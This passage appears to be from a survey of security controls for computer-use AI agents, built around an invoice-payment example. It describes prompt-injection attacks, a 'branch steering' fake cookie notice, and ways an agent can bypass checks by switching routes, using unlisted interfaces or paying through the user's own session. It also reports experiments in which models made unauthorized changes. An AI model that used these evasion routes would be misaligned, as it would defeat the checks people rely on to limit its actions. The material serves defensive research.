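| Read Documents and connect to the bank | The agent can read the tax returns and set up a standing order | No problem for this task |
| Read this invoice and connect to the bank | The agent can pay 2,400 euros, or pay twice | It can't check earlier invoices for a changed account number |
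| Read this invoice, with no network | No problem for this task | It can't reach the bank |

The middle rule is both too broad and too narrow. As with Windows containers, a list of files and addresses cannot limit the amount.

Zhao and colleagues propose redesigning the operating system so that an agent must declare its inputs, its outputs, the websites it needs and the points where a person must approve before it starts. The system would then build an environment containing only the matching functions. An agent that hadn't declared network access, for example, would have no function for using the network. Passwords and sign-in cookies would stay in a separate gateway, so the agent could use a bank session without being able to copy it. The design is attractive, but existing programs would have to be changed to run inside it, and it is still conceptual, with no measurements to support it.

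CSAgent is a more modest design that keeps today's apps and adds a check before each of the agent's actions. Gong, Li and colleagues first described it in *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (September 2025, last revised January 2026).

### Rules for each app, function and intent

CSAgent treats the agent as unreliable because it may misunderstand the person, invent a step or follow instructions planted in a web page. CSAgent trusts the person's request, the readings it takes from the operating system and its own policies. An attacker can therefore change what the agent tries to do, but shouldn't be able to change the facts CSAgent checks.

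The policies for one app are in a file called a *context space*. It lists the functions an agent can use in that app, such as sending an e-mail or changing a setting, and gives each a risk level:

- *Normal* functions are harmless, such as reading the system time. CSAgent always allows them.
- *Conditional* functions are safe in some circumstances, such as sending an e-mail. CSAgent checks their rules.
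- *Dangerous* functions, such as resetting the system, need special handling, for example a person's confirmation.

Under each conditional function, the file lists the intents a person might have for using it, with separate rules for each. Gong and colleagues give the example of deleting a file. If the person wants to clear out temporary files, the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough. If they want to delete one particular file, they must have mentioned it, and the system mustn't depend on it. If they want to tidy up duplicates, CSAgent must verify that the files are duplicates or out of date, and a recent backup must exist.

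A *context* is any fact that a rule can consult. It can come from the person's request, the operating system, the details of the action or the agent's history. CSAgent keeps the current values in a list called the context vector, *CV*. If *P(i)* is the set of rules for a function under intent *i*, CSAgent allows the function only when

∀ rule ∈ *P(i)*: validate(rule.constraint, *CV*) = true

The formula requires every rule for that intent to hold at that moment. An empty set of rules passes automatically, so a developer who carelessly leaves an intent's policy empty would permit the function outright.

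### A policy for the 240-euro payment

A bank could write a policy like the following for its app. The structure and most field names follow the paper, while the function, intent and context names are illustrative:

```json
{
  "prepare_payment": {
    "desc": "Creates a payment draft",
    "sec_level": "conditional",
    "policies": {
      "pay_invoice": [
        { "ctx_id": "draft_amount",
          "constraint": "draft_amount = requested_amount",
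          "guidance": "The amount differs from your request." },
        { "ctx_id": "draft_account",
          "constraint": "draft_account = saved_payee_account",
          "guidance": "You have not saved this account for the supplier." },
        { "ctx_id": "is_recurring",
          "constraint": "is_recurring = false",
          "guidance": "You asked for a single payment." },
        { "ctx_id": "drafts_this_task",
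          "constraint": "drafts_this_task = 0",
          "guidance": "The agent has already drafted a payment." }
      ]
    }
  },
  "release_payment": {
    "desc": "Sends a drafted payment",
    "sec_level": "dangerous"
  }
}
```

The policy compares the draft with the amount in the person's request and with the account the person has saved at the bank, so the policy itself contains neither the number 240 nor the supplier's name. The bank can therefore give every customer the same file, which still enforces each customer's own limit. The permission manifest for websites couldn't do this.

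The last rule uses the agent's history to prevent a duplicate, which a five-minute time limit on a Windows container couldn't do. The person must still confirm before the draft is released.

The weak point is "requested_amount". CSAgent can extract it from a request like "pay the 240-euro invoice from my supplier". But if the person says only "pay the invoice", the amount is in a document that the supplier wrote, and CSAgent must either accept the amount in the document or ask the person.

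### How CSAgent's policies come about

Developers don't have to write these files by hand. For commands and program interfaces, a language model (DeepSeek-R1 in the prototype) reads the documentation, rates each function's risk, predicts the intents and writes rules for them. This happens before anyone uses the app, so the model doesn't need to be fast.

Apps that people operate through a screen rarely have such documentation, so for Android apps CSAgent uses the source code instead. It searches for interface files, and the model picks out the *event handlers*, the code that runs when someone presses a button. A separate analysis tool then traces what each handler triggers. From this, the model can infer that one button opens a menu and another deletes an account.

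Gong and colleagues report that this method found 93% more interface elements than AutoDroid, which explores an app by operating it, and about four times as many as UI-CTX, which analyses an app's code without a language model. It missed some elements that the other tools found, mostly ones that only open menus, which the researchers had told the model to ignore.

The files can be long. Apps averaged about 150 policies each in the Android tests and 120 in the command-line tests. A bank's security team could read 150 policies but would be tempted to skim them.

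### From the request to the tap

When the person asks the agent to pay the invoice, CSAgent works like this:

1. It sends the request to the agent and, at the same time, to a second language model that extracts the intent.
2. The second model receives the list of intents from the context space. It selects "pay_invoice" and extracts the amount, 240 euros. CSAgent compares the wording of the request with the descriptions of the intents to catch a missing choice or settle on one of several.
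3. The agent reads the invoice, fills in the form and decides to tap "Prepare".
4. CSAgent identifies the function. A call to a program interface names its function, and so does a command. For a tap, CSAgent captures the structure of the screen, finds the element at the tap's coordinates and looks up its identifier.
5. It updates the contexts that change often and checks the four rules.
6. If they all hold, the tap goes ahead. Otherwise, CSAgent asks the person or gives the agent the guidance text so that it can try something else.

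In the fourth step, CSAgent turns a click at a position into a named function, which a desktop version of the permission manifest would also need to do. This depends on the app describing its screen properly, and many apps don't. A tap on "Prepare" also doesn't include an amount, so CSAgent would have to read the amount from the form or remember what the agent typed.

Gong and colleagues call CSAgent an operating system service, but in the prototype the agent's own framework calls it before and after each action. A framework that doesn't make these calls avoids the checks. The driver that enforces website manifests had the same weakness. Complete mediation, meaning a check on every action, would require the operating system to intercept the agent's actions itself.

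### What the tests found

Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent with three existing benchmarks, one for each way of operating a computer. Agents run commands in AgentBench's operating system tasks, call program interfaces in AgentDojo's settings, such as a bank and an office, and use the screen of an Android phone in AndroidWorld. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 for text and Seed1.6 for images.

AgentDojo includes its own prompt injection attacks. For the other two, the researchers paired requests with mismatched actions and checked whether CSAgent blocked those actions.

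The researchers compared four setups: an agent with no protection, CSAgent, a version of CSAgent whose policies they had improved after testing, and an agent they called PVAgent, which uses a language model to generate policies and check actions while it works.

| | No protection | PVAgent | CSAgent | Refined CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 46.61% | 4.14% | 0% | 0% |
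| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 54.26% | 33.03% | 41.61% | 54.23% |
| AgentBench: attacks that succeeded | Not given | 1.00% | 0.11% | 0% |
| AndroidWorld: attacks that succeeded | Not given | 5.09% | 1.21% | 0% |

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, which most resemble the invoice, 45% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against CSAgent. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 60% to 41%. Refinement raised it to 56%. For tasks in the chat program Slack, the share fell further, from 65% to 18%, and refinement raised it only to 38%.

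A careful system should produce some of these failures. Many AgentDojo tasks depend on information from e-mails or websites, which CSAgent treated as untrusted, so it blocked the action. In real use, it could have asked the person and continued, though that would give them another prompt to answer.

CSAgent added less than 5% to the running time on each benchmark, while PVAgent added 34% on AndroidWorld, 59% on AgentBench and 104% on AgentDojo. CSAgent is fast because it uses its model once per request and otherwise compares values. This extra model use tripled the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) for AgentBench's short tasks, but added under 7% for AndroidWorld's long ones.

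The paper's figures for lost task success are hard to reconcile. The abstract reports a 5.42% decrease, while the evaluation reports both a drop below 5% on every benchmark and an average drop of 15.58%. The 15.58% figure is for the policies as the model first wrote them, and the 5.42% figure is probably for the refined ones. A developer who installs CSAgent without refining the policies should expect the larger loss.

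Gong and colleagues also tried letting the agent reconsider after a refusal. On AgentDojo this cut the loss to about 10%, but it added 21% to the running time and let 0.455% of attacks through.

### Results that the test design favours

The refined version's scores are the least reliable. To improve the AgentDojo policies, the researchers gave the model logs from both the task tests and the attack tests, then repeated the process until the scores stopped rising or were high enough. This took an average of 7.25 rounds per context space. The refined policies were therefore tuned on the same tests that produced their final scores. The first policies were created without access to the test cases, so their results are a better guide to how CSAgent would handle a new app.

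The attacks on AgentBench and AndroidWorld also suit CSAgent, because a check based on intent should catch actions unrelated to the request. If the person asks for a weather report and the agent tries to delete a file, no listed intent allows the deletion. A fraudulent invoice is harder to catch, since the person did ask for a payment and only the account number is wrong.

The researchers built PVAgent themselves, modelling it on other people's systems. It shows that checking with a model at every turn can be slow, but the systems it imitates might score differently. CSAgent also had an advantage because it used a stronger model to write its policies, though this is a real benefit of writing them in advance.

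None of the attackers had studied CSAgent's rules and looked for an attack that would satisfy them. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a model that resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor, but when testers wrote new attacks for that model, far more succeeded. Fixed rules should hold up better than a model's judgement because clever wording can't change them. But an attacker can still look for a function that is rated harmless in the policies, and a benchmark of ready-made attacks doesn't measure how easy that is.

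Gong and colleagues also offer a proof that CSAgent never carries out an unsafe operation. They define a conditional function as safe if its rules hold, so the proof shows that CSAgent enforces its policies, but not that the policies are good. They also count anything a person has authorized as safe, which is generous given that testers of Claude Code approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. They offer a companion theorem that CSAgent doesn't prevent legitimate operations. This is true by the paper's definition, but the AgentDojo results show how many legitimate tasks CSAgent prevented in practice.

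### Letting a model write a policy for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes Conseca, which creates a separate policy for each task when the request arrives. A language model writes the policy from the request, information that the developer has marked as trusted, and descriptions of the available tools. A separate program, which contains no model, then checks each action against the policy. If the program blocks an action, it returns a reason, and the agent can propose something else or ask the person to confirm.

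Conseca's model could write "one payment, 240 euros, to this account" directly into the policy for the invoice. Nobody would have to predict the "pay_invoice" intent months earlier, and an unusual request wouldn't fall outside a list of predicted intents. If the person wants to pay the invoice in two halves a week apart, a new policy can allow this, while the bank's ready-made policy would block the first payment.

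The disadvantage is that nobody reviews a Conseca policy before the agent starts work. A mistake in the policy affects only one task, but it may be gone before anyone notices. With CSAgent, a mistake affects every customer, but the bank only has to find and fix it once.

This approach may be faster than PVAgent's long delays suggest. Conseca uses its model once per request, like CSAgent, and its check before each action needs no model. If PVAgent calls its model before each action, Conseca should be considerably faster.

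Conseca also limits what the model that writes the policy may read, because a line hidden in the invoice could add an exception to the policy. But without reading the invoice, the model can't get the amount unless the person has stated it. CSAgent's policy has the same problem with "requested_amount".

### Fixing the plan before reading the screen

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) go further by keeping the model that makes decisions from seeing the screen. They build on CaMeL, an earlier system for agents that call tools. One model, the planner, reads only the person's request and writes a complete program for the task. A second model looks at the screen and supplies information the program needs, such as where a button is or whether a login page is open, but it can't add steps to the program.

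For the invoice, the program might open the file, ask for the account number, open the bank's app, check whether a login page has appeared, type the details and press "Prepare". If the invoice contained an instruction to send three bank statements to a stranger, the planner would never read it, and the program would have no step for sending them.

The planner has to prepare for everything that might appear. Programs for the computer tasks averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each program was fallback code that didn't run.

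According to the paper, the method keeps "up to 57%" of a leading model's performance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, it completed 62 of 109 tasks (56.9%) when it had five attempts at each. On a single attempt, it completed 31 (28.4%), failing more than two thirds of the tasks that the same model could apparently do without the protection.

Allowing five attempts is reasonable when the failures can be discarded, but it is a poor idea for payments because each failed attempt might leave behind a draft or something worse. For payments, the single-attempt figure is therefore the one that matters.

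The reported improvement of up to 19% for small models is based on a score that counts a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. The score also includes 30 tasks that the benchmark marks as successful by default. With one attempt at each of the 339 automatically scored tasks, the protected agent completed 15.0%.

These numbers will probably improve, because success depended mostly on the planner and the models in the study are about a year old. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, the best completed 12. The protection added 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent used, while a variant that consulted the planner again at every step added 29.6 times as many.

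| | CSAgent | Conseca | CaMeL for computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the limits** | The app's developer and a model | A model | A model |
| **When they take shape** | Before anyone uses the app | When the request arrives | When the request arrives, before the agent sees the screen |
| **What they restrict** | Each function, according to intent | Each proposed action | Which steps can run, and in what order |
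| **An unexpected but useful step** | Blocked unless a listed intent allows it | Blocked unless the policy allows it | Impossible unless the planner foresaw it |

The reported losses aren't directly comparable, since the researchers used different tasks and models. But CSAgent and CaMeL both became safer by preventing what the agent read from changing what it could do, and both completed fewer of the tasks in which the agent needed to learn something along the way. For example, a restriction that stops an agent from checking last year's invoices for a changed account number leaves the person less safe against fraud.

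CSAgent and CaMeL could work together. Foerster and colleagues left out the original CaMeL's tool policies because a click at a position has no meaning on its own. They suggest translating clicks into meaningful actions as future work. CSAgent already does this for apps whose source code it can analyse.

### When the request is ambiguous

CSAgent's rules are exact, but a language model selects which rules apply. Sharma and Shah acknowledge this limit in agent systems generally, which can enforce a decision exactly even though the classifier behind it is only probably right.

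Gong and colleagues expect that choosing the wrong intent will usually make the rules fail, so the mistake blocks an action instead of allowing a harmful one. This is often true of the payment policy. If the person writes "file the invoice from my supplier" and the extractor wrongly selects "pay_invoice", the first rule fails because the request mentions no amount.

But suppose the person writes "file the 240-euro invoice from my supplier". If the agent makes the same mistake as the extractor, it can prepare a payment that nobody wanted, because all four rules hold: the amount now matches, the account is the saved one, the payment isn't recurring and there is no earlier draft. The two models may well make the same mistake, since they read the same sentence. The person would still see the draft before releasing it.

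Comparing the request with the intent descriptions is of limited help here because it scores how similar two texts are in meaning, and "pay the invoice" is quite similar to "don't pay the invoice yet".

### When the app changes

A new version of the bank's app might add instant transfers or rename the "Prepare" button. CSAgent's toolchain can read the developer's list of changes, write policies for new functions and revise or remove old ones. If the toolchain misses a change, CSAgent fails to find the function and asks the person or tells the agent to replan. This is much safer than a website manifest, in which a rule for a renamed button simply stops matching.

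Asking the user about every unlisted element would soon become tiresome, because the model is designed to skip elements that only open menus. Allowing all unlisted elements would avoid those questions, but it would also let the agent use the new instant transfer without the user's approval.

The bank also has to take part, because CSAgent needs an app's source code to write policies for the app's screens, and banks don't usually publish theirs. An app whose developer has never heard of CSAgent would have no context space.

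CSAgent also learns from its users: when someone allows an action it refused, it records this as a sign that the policy may be too strict. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all permission prompts, so such a record would heavily favour loosening the rules. Because all users share the same policies, a developer who accepts the suggestions without checking them could weaken protection for careful users because others approved actions carelessly.

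### Whether the readings are true

CSAgent's defence against prompt injection assumes that attackers can't alter the contexts. In the AgentDojo tests, Gong and colleagues treated online sources (such as websites and e-mail) as untrusted and local sources (such as files and calendars) as trusted.

Saving the invoice to Documents exposes a problem with this division. CSAgent wouldn't trust the account number in the original e-mail, but it would trust the same number in the saved file. A rule that compared the draft with the invoice would therefore approve a fraudster's account. The policy above avoids this by comparing the draft with the account saved at the bank, but that check can't work for a new supplier, which has no saved account.

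Readings can also be out of date. To save time, CSAgent sorts contexts by how often they change and refreshes some of them, such as system settings, only when it loads or switches to an app's context space. If the person tightens a setting while the agent is working, CSAgent may keep using the old value. Saltzer and Schroeder's suspicion of stored permission checks applies here too. Even a fresh reading can be wrong if the screen changes between the check and the agent's tap.

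Attackers can also fake what appears on the screen. Foerster and colleagues call their version of this attack *branch steering*. Many of the planner's programs begin by closing any cookie notice, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. When the program requested the notice's location, the second model returned the location of the fake one, and the click opened the attacker's website. The attack didn't need to add instructions to the program, because closing a cookie notice was already one of its branches.

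They tried two defences. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, which stopped the fake notice in simple banners but not in more complex ones that replaced the advertisement's label. The second asked another model to confirm the location, but this didn't stop a second attack, in which tiny changes to an image's pixels misled the model that looked at the screen. CSAgent looks up an element's identifier instead of judging its appearance, which should make it harder to fool in an app whose code it has analysed, but it has less to rely on when the app displays somebody else's web page.

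### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An agent can do damage even when each of its steps is allowed. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that fetches data, summarises it, writes the summary to a document and uploads the document. The user may have allowed each of these functions, but running them in this order can send confidential data outside the company.

Paying the invoice involves a similar chain of actions. The agent may read recent transactions to check that the supplier hasn't already received the money, prepare the payment, and e-mail the supplier to say it is coming. If the invoice contains a request for "proof of funds", the agent might include the account balance in that e-mail, which goes to an address the person approved.

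CSAgent has some protection against this. Its rules can use the agent's history, and the extractor predicts a sensible order of steps, so CSAgent can detect an action that comes out of order. But the e-mail comes at the expected point, so the order check would not catch it. Only one app's context space is active at a time, so the bank app's policy can't control what the agent later writes in the e-mail app, and the e-mail app's policy would need a rule about what the agent had read in the bank app. The agent may also be able to reach the same result through another interface with different rules.

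Zhao and colleagues propose labelling the data. The balance would carry a "bank" label, the summary that includes it would inherit the label, and the system would block the e-mail or ask the person to approve it. This addresses the chain directly, but a language model's output can draw on anything it has read. Once the agent has seen the balance, the system can't be sure that any later sentence is free of it, so even the harmless message "your payment is coming" would carry the label. The person would have to approve nearly every message the agent wrote after opening the bank's app.

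Fixed templates would reduce the prompts. If the agent could send only "We will pay invoice number ___ on ___", the system could check both blanks. Zhao and colleagues concede that an agent could still leak information through the timing of its messages or its choice among permitted options. They aim to make such leaks too slow to be practical. This works for a folder of tax returns but less well for an account balance, which is only a few digits long.

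## One action, several routes: authorization across interfaces

CSAgent checks taps, commands and calls to program interfaces, but many controls cover only one way of acting. If a bank stops agents from pressing "Pay" in its app, an agent may still be able to send the same 240 euros with a command, a script or a request to a tool server. The button, command, script and request are all *routes*, or ways of producing the same effect.

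Agents have ordinary reasons to change routes. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, each of which could be attempted either on the screen or with commands. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command-line agent completed 48.2%, or 69.3% after the researchers filled gaps in its skills. An agent that can't get a button to work may therefore sensibly try a command, even if the button failed because somebody had blocked it. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) found that a coding agent may still be able to perform a restricted operation with the tools it is allowed to use, and it advises developers to test for such paths.

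Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose a protocol that covers all the routes to an effect. In their example, an agent has permission to give someone read access to one particular repository, a shared store of files and their history. Guarding the dialog where people normally do this leaves several gaps:

- A command may change the same stored permissions through code that nobody guarded.
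- The agent may get approval in the dialog and use it for a call to the program interface, which has different defaults. The dialog might grant access for a week, for example, and the call might grant it indefinitely.
- The repository's name may come to refer to a different repository after the approval.
- The agent may read a confidential file through one interface and send it to an outsider through another, with permission for each step.

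### From a list of routes to a receipt

The protocol has six parts:

1. **List the routes.** The people responsible for the system start with each *sink*, the component that makes a change permanent. For the repository, this is the database of access rights. They work backwards to every button, command, program interface, script and tool server that can reach it, and record these routes in a numbered version of an *inventory*.
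2. **Show that each route passes a check.** They describe the routes as a graph, and a program confirms that no path leads from an entry point to a sink without crossing a checkpoint.
3. **Translate the request.** Each route has a *normalizer*, which turns its clicks, commands or calls into a common description of the effect. The description has ten fields, including the operation, the resource and the recipient. The normalizer must write out every default and reject a request that lacks a field.
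4. **Issue a ticket.** A *broker*, a program outside the agent, compares the description with the *grant*, the record of what the agent may do and until when. If the grant allows the effect, the broker takes a snapshot of the repository's current state and issues a *ticket*, a single-use permission for this effect by this route.
5. **Check again at the moment of change.** Software next to the sink translates the request afresh and compares the effect, route, grant and current state with the ticket. If anything differs, it refuses. The comparison, the use of the ticket and the change itself happen as one indivisible step, so nothing can alter the state in between.
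6. **Require a receipt.** The sink returns a *receipt*, a record of the state before and after the change. The system reports success only if the receipt matches the ticket.

The graph check has a short formal version. Let *R* be the inventory, *u* the entry point of a route *r*, *d* its sink, and *Cut* the set of checkpoints. If *V(π)* is the set of points on a path *π*, the condition is

∀ *r* ∈ *R*, ∀ *π* from *u* to *d*: *V(π)* ∩ *Cut* ≠ ∅

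Every path must contain at least one checkpoint. This is complete mediation, but only for the routes on the list.

Two routes to the same effect should get the same decision, but they can't share a ticket. If the agent presents the dialog's ticket on the command line, the system cancels it, and the agent has to request a new one for the command. Zhu and Wang want to keep an approval for one route from covering another route's defaults, but if the command's normalizer misses a default, the broker will miss it again when issuing the new ticket. The more certain benefits are that the system rechecks the current state and records that the agent switched routes.

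### The invoice, with a changed recipient

Zhu and Wang don't model payments (their closest effect is an entry in a ledger), but their ten fields fit the invoice well:

| Field | Value for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Principal | The agent, acting for the customer |
| Operation | Send a payment |
| Resource | The customer's current account |
| Recipient | The supplier's entry in the customer's list of payees |
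| Fields | The invoice number, as the payment reference |
| Quantity | 240 euros |
| Purpose | Paying this invoice |
| Data class | Financial |
| State key | The record whose current version the bank must check |
| Sink | The bank's payment system |

Suppose the person approves this payment and the agent gets a ticket for the bank's website. A planted instruction then leads the agent to submit a different payee. The new description doesn't match the ticket, so the bank refuses the payment.

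The recipient can also change while the request stays the same, if somebody edits the supplier's entry in the list of payees to point to another account. The ticket's snapshot records which account the name referred to when the person approved the payment, so the bank would refuse this payment too. But if the fraudster's account number was already in the entry by then, the snapshot matches the entry and the money goes to the fraudster.

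A payment can also go through without the agent finding out, for instance if the connection fails just after the bank sends the money. Without a receipt, the protocol reports the outcome as "indeterminate" instead of refused, and the agent should ask the bank what happened before trying again. All tickets for the same request also share an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the sink accepts only once, so an agent that loses its connection to the website and switches to the app can't pay twice under the same request. If it opens a new request for the same invoice, however, it gets a new key, and only a limit on the total number or amount of payments would stop it from paying again. The protocol allows for such limits, but the tests don't cover them.

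*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) concentrates on this stage. Its system reserves an approval until the service confirms the outcome. It allows a replacement request only when it has evidence that the original had no effect and has made sure that the original can't still arrive late. In tests with the payment company Stripe, all 210 trials matched the outcomes specified in advance. However, in separate tests, the strictest setting, which requires each action to match an approved list exactly, lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points.

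### Approvals that no longer fit

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security notices about flaws in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments it hadn't shown to the person. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, a product would still run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it. The notices show that such flaws occur in real products, but not how often they cause harm.

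Agents don't reliably detect these changes on their own. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, five models had instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or a condition changed. Without a notification, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. Notifying the models reduced these counts to one and zero. Some of the changes to approval or conditions were impossible for the models to detect, but they also missed many that their tools would have revealed.

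Checking at the sink takes little time. Santos-Grueiro's version added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds. The check is harder to arrange when the person's computer holds the approval and the bank holds the money, because the bank can't know whether the person has just changed their mind. Santos-Grueiro proposes a *reservation*, a single-use permission for one exact effect that expires after a set time. The bank can check it without contacting the person's computer again. But if the person withdraws their approval after the computer issues the reservation, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires.

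### The seconds between looking and clicking

An agent that works through the screen needs a check just before it acts, even if nobody has changed the approval, because the screen may have changed since the agent's last screenshot. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The delay between screenshot and click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, report delays of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for agents on Android phones. During the delay, a window may open or the page layout may change, so a click aimed at "Save draft" could land on "Pay".

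Xu's remedy compares the screen with the earlier screenshot just before the agent clicks. It stopped the agent in all 180 trials where an attacker changed the windows on the screen, raised no false alarms and took less than a tenth of a second. But it missed nearly all invisible changes to a web page.

A check at the sink doesn't depend on how the screen looks. If a stray click lands on "Pay", the bank refuses the payment request because the agent has no ticket for it. The check covers only the effects that somebody has put behind it. If the same click closes a document without saving it, the protocol probably won't help.

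### Steps that are harmful only together

The broker also checks what the agent has already done. When an agent reads a confidential document, the system returns a *handle*, a labelled reference to what the agent read. If the agent later uses that handle in a message to an outsider, the broker treats the two steps together as another effect, disclosure, which the grant must also allow. The label stays with the handle across interfaces, so the broker makes the same decision whether the agent reads the document on the screen and sends it through a tool server or does both with commands.

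A computer that uses several separate controls can easily lose such protection. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a class of failures in which a fact that matters for security disappears or changes meaning between one control and the next. For example, the e-mail program might have no place to store the bank app's label on the account balance.

Handles also miss much of what a screen agent reads. If the agent reads the balance in a screenshot and types it into an e-mail, no handle connects the two steps. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that screenshots, the clipboard, shared files and other channels would need their own rules or a stronger way of tracking information.

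### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang prove six results about the protocol, using nine assumptions:

- *Complete list*: the inventory and graph match the real system exactly.
- *Sound list check*: the program that checks the graph accepts only valid ones.
- *Accurate translation*: each description matches what the sink actually does.
- *Trustworthy facts*: identities, grants, history, current state and time come from reliable, up-to-date sources.
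- *Lasting labels*: labels and request numbers survive a change of interface.
- *Neutral policy*: the decision doesn't depend on the interface.
- *Indivisible change*: the final check, the use of the ticket and the change happen together.
- *Faithful receipts*: every change leaves a lasting record that matches it.
- *No forgery*: nobody can fake a ticket, receipt or other protected record.

| Result | Assumptions it needs |
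|---|---|
| Every change made through the protocol has one listed route and does what its description states | All except lasting labels and neutral policy |
| The same effect gets the same decision on every route, but a ticket works on only one | Accurate translation, trustworthy facts, neutral policy, indivisible change, no forgery |
| Changing interfaces can't make a forbidden effect possible, or a forbidden combination that the rules describe | All nine |
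| A ticket fails if the relevant state has changed or the grant has expired | Trustworthy facts, indivisible change, no forgery |
| Every reported success has a matching receipt, and one request causes at most one change | Indivisible change, faithful receipts, no forgery |
| All the changes in a run stay within what the grants allow | All nine |

The protections against a changed recipient and a double payment don't require a complete list of routes, because they apply only to requests that reach the check. A bank could therefore benefit from adding late checks even if it had overlooked a route. But all nine assumptions must hold for it to be sure that an agent can't get around a ban by switching interfaces.

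Authorization depends on trustworthy facts, so the attribution problem applies here too. If the agent clicks in the person's own session, the bank can't tell which of them made a payment, so it would have to either require a ticket for the person's payments too or accept the agent's payments without one.

### Tests of a reference model

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on a reference model, a program that simulates documents, messages, calendars, support tickets, a ledger and access rights. The model has 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document or granting access. Each family can be reached through five interfaces (screen, command line, program interface, script and MCP), which makes 60 routes.

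They ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two runtimes, one that passes requests directly and one that puts them in a queue. This produced 3,464 traces, which are step-by-step records of what happened:

| Scenario | Traces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The grant allows the effect | 960 | Change made |
| The grant doesn't allow the effect | 960 | Denied |
| The agent tries a forbidden effect by another route | 768 | Denied |
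| The agent uses a ticket on the wrong route | 192 | Change made after a new ticket |
| The state changes after the ticket | 192 | Denied |
| The agent uses an unlisted interface | 192 | Denied |
| Permitted steps add up to a forbidden disclosure | 200 | Denied |

The totals are 960 changes with the original ticket, 2,312 denials and 192 changes after the agent obtained a new ticket. Every trace ended as the researchers specified. They also introduced 24 faults into the description of the routes, such as a path around the checkpoint, and the validation program caught all of them.

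Another comparison shows what each part of the protocol contributes. A guard on one interface gave the right result in 576 of the 1,732 scenarios (33.3%), while one policy shared by all routes did so in 1,440 (83.1%). The shared policy missed 96 route switches, 96 late changes and 100 harmful combinations. These percentages depend on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers included, so they don't show how common the problems are. The route switches count as errors only because the protocol forbids sharing tickets, and the full protocol makes the same changes in the end.

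Zhu and Wang wrote the rules, the simulation and the expected answers, so a perfect score mainly shows that their program follows their design. It doesn't show that the protocol would work on Windows or Linux. The model's normalizers received structured data, whereas a real system would have to interpret mouse clicks and free-form commands. In further tests, they imitated the message formats of two existing agent systems but didn't run the protocol inside either one. They keep their code and traces private, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

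### Who could list every route?

The protocol's main drawback is the work of maintaining the inventory. Somebody has to find every route and update the list whenever a relevant button, command, script, tool or sink changes. Each update also invalidates the tickets that agents already hold.

The broker refuses any request that reaches it from an unlisted route, but the protocol can't stop a request that takes a forgotten route straight to the sink. Tong and colleagues' design has the same problem. It makes the system's maintainers responsible for the list, and the prototype doesn't search for missing routes.

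Simpler lists have often been incomplete. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) found that 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists of forbidden commands they studied failed to block some of what they were meant to block, and that repairing a list would require adding 217 commands on average.

A bank is in a good position to list the routes to its own payments because every payment must reach its servers, whether the customer uses the app, the website or an API. A company that hosts repositories could do the same for access rights.

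On a general-purpose computer, the maker of the operating system could handle much of the authorization for file access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that on POSIX systems such as Linux, almost every attempt to read stored data goes through one *system call*, a program's request to the kernel. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that checks a coding agent's system calls before the kernel carries them out. One check can then cover many tools, so nobody has to list every command that might open the tax returns.

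But a system call reveals little about what happens inside an application or, as with Windows containers, at the other end of an encrypted connection to the bank. The application's developer knows which buttons and commands cause which effects, but doesn't know what other programs the person has installed. So the work would have to be divided. The system's maker could cover files and devices, developers could list the effects and routes in their own applications, and online services could guard their own sinks. Someone would still have to check that the lists fit together, and the person could add a new route by installing a plug-in.

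Scripts make this harder, because an agent can write a new one whenever it needs to. Zhu and Wang recommend either offering agents a fixed set of operations with defined inputs or leaving script access outside the protected system, rather than trying to work out what an arbitrary script will do. That is reasonable for an agent that pays invoices, but it would make a coding agent much less useful.

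Reducing the number of routes is probably more practical than listing them all. A company could run its invoice agent in a container that gives it access to only one payment tool. The checkpoint could also hold the only credentials for the bank, as it does in Tong and colleagues' design, so that an agent using a forgotten route could not sign in. This is much harder on a home computer, where the person may already be signed in to the bank in their browser. An agent that can operate that browser can bypass the checkpoint by paying through the person's session.
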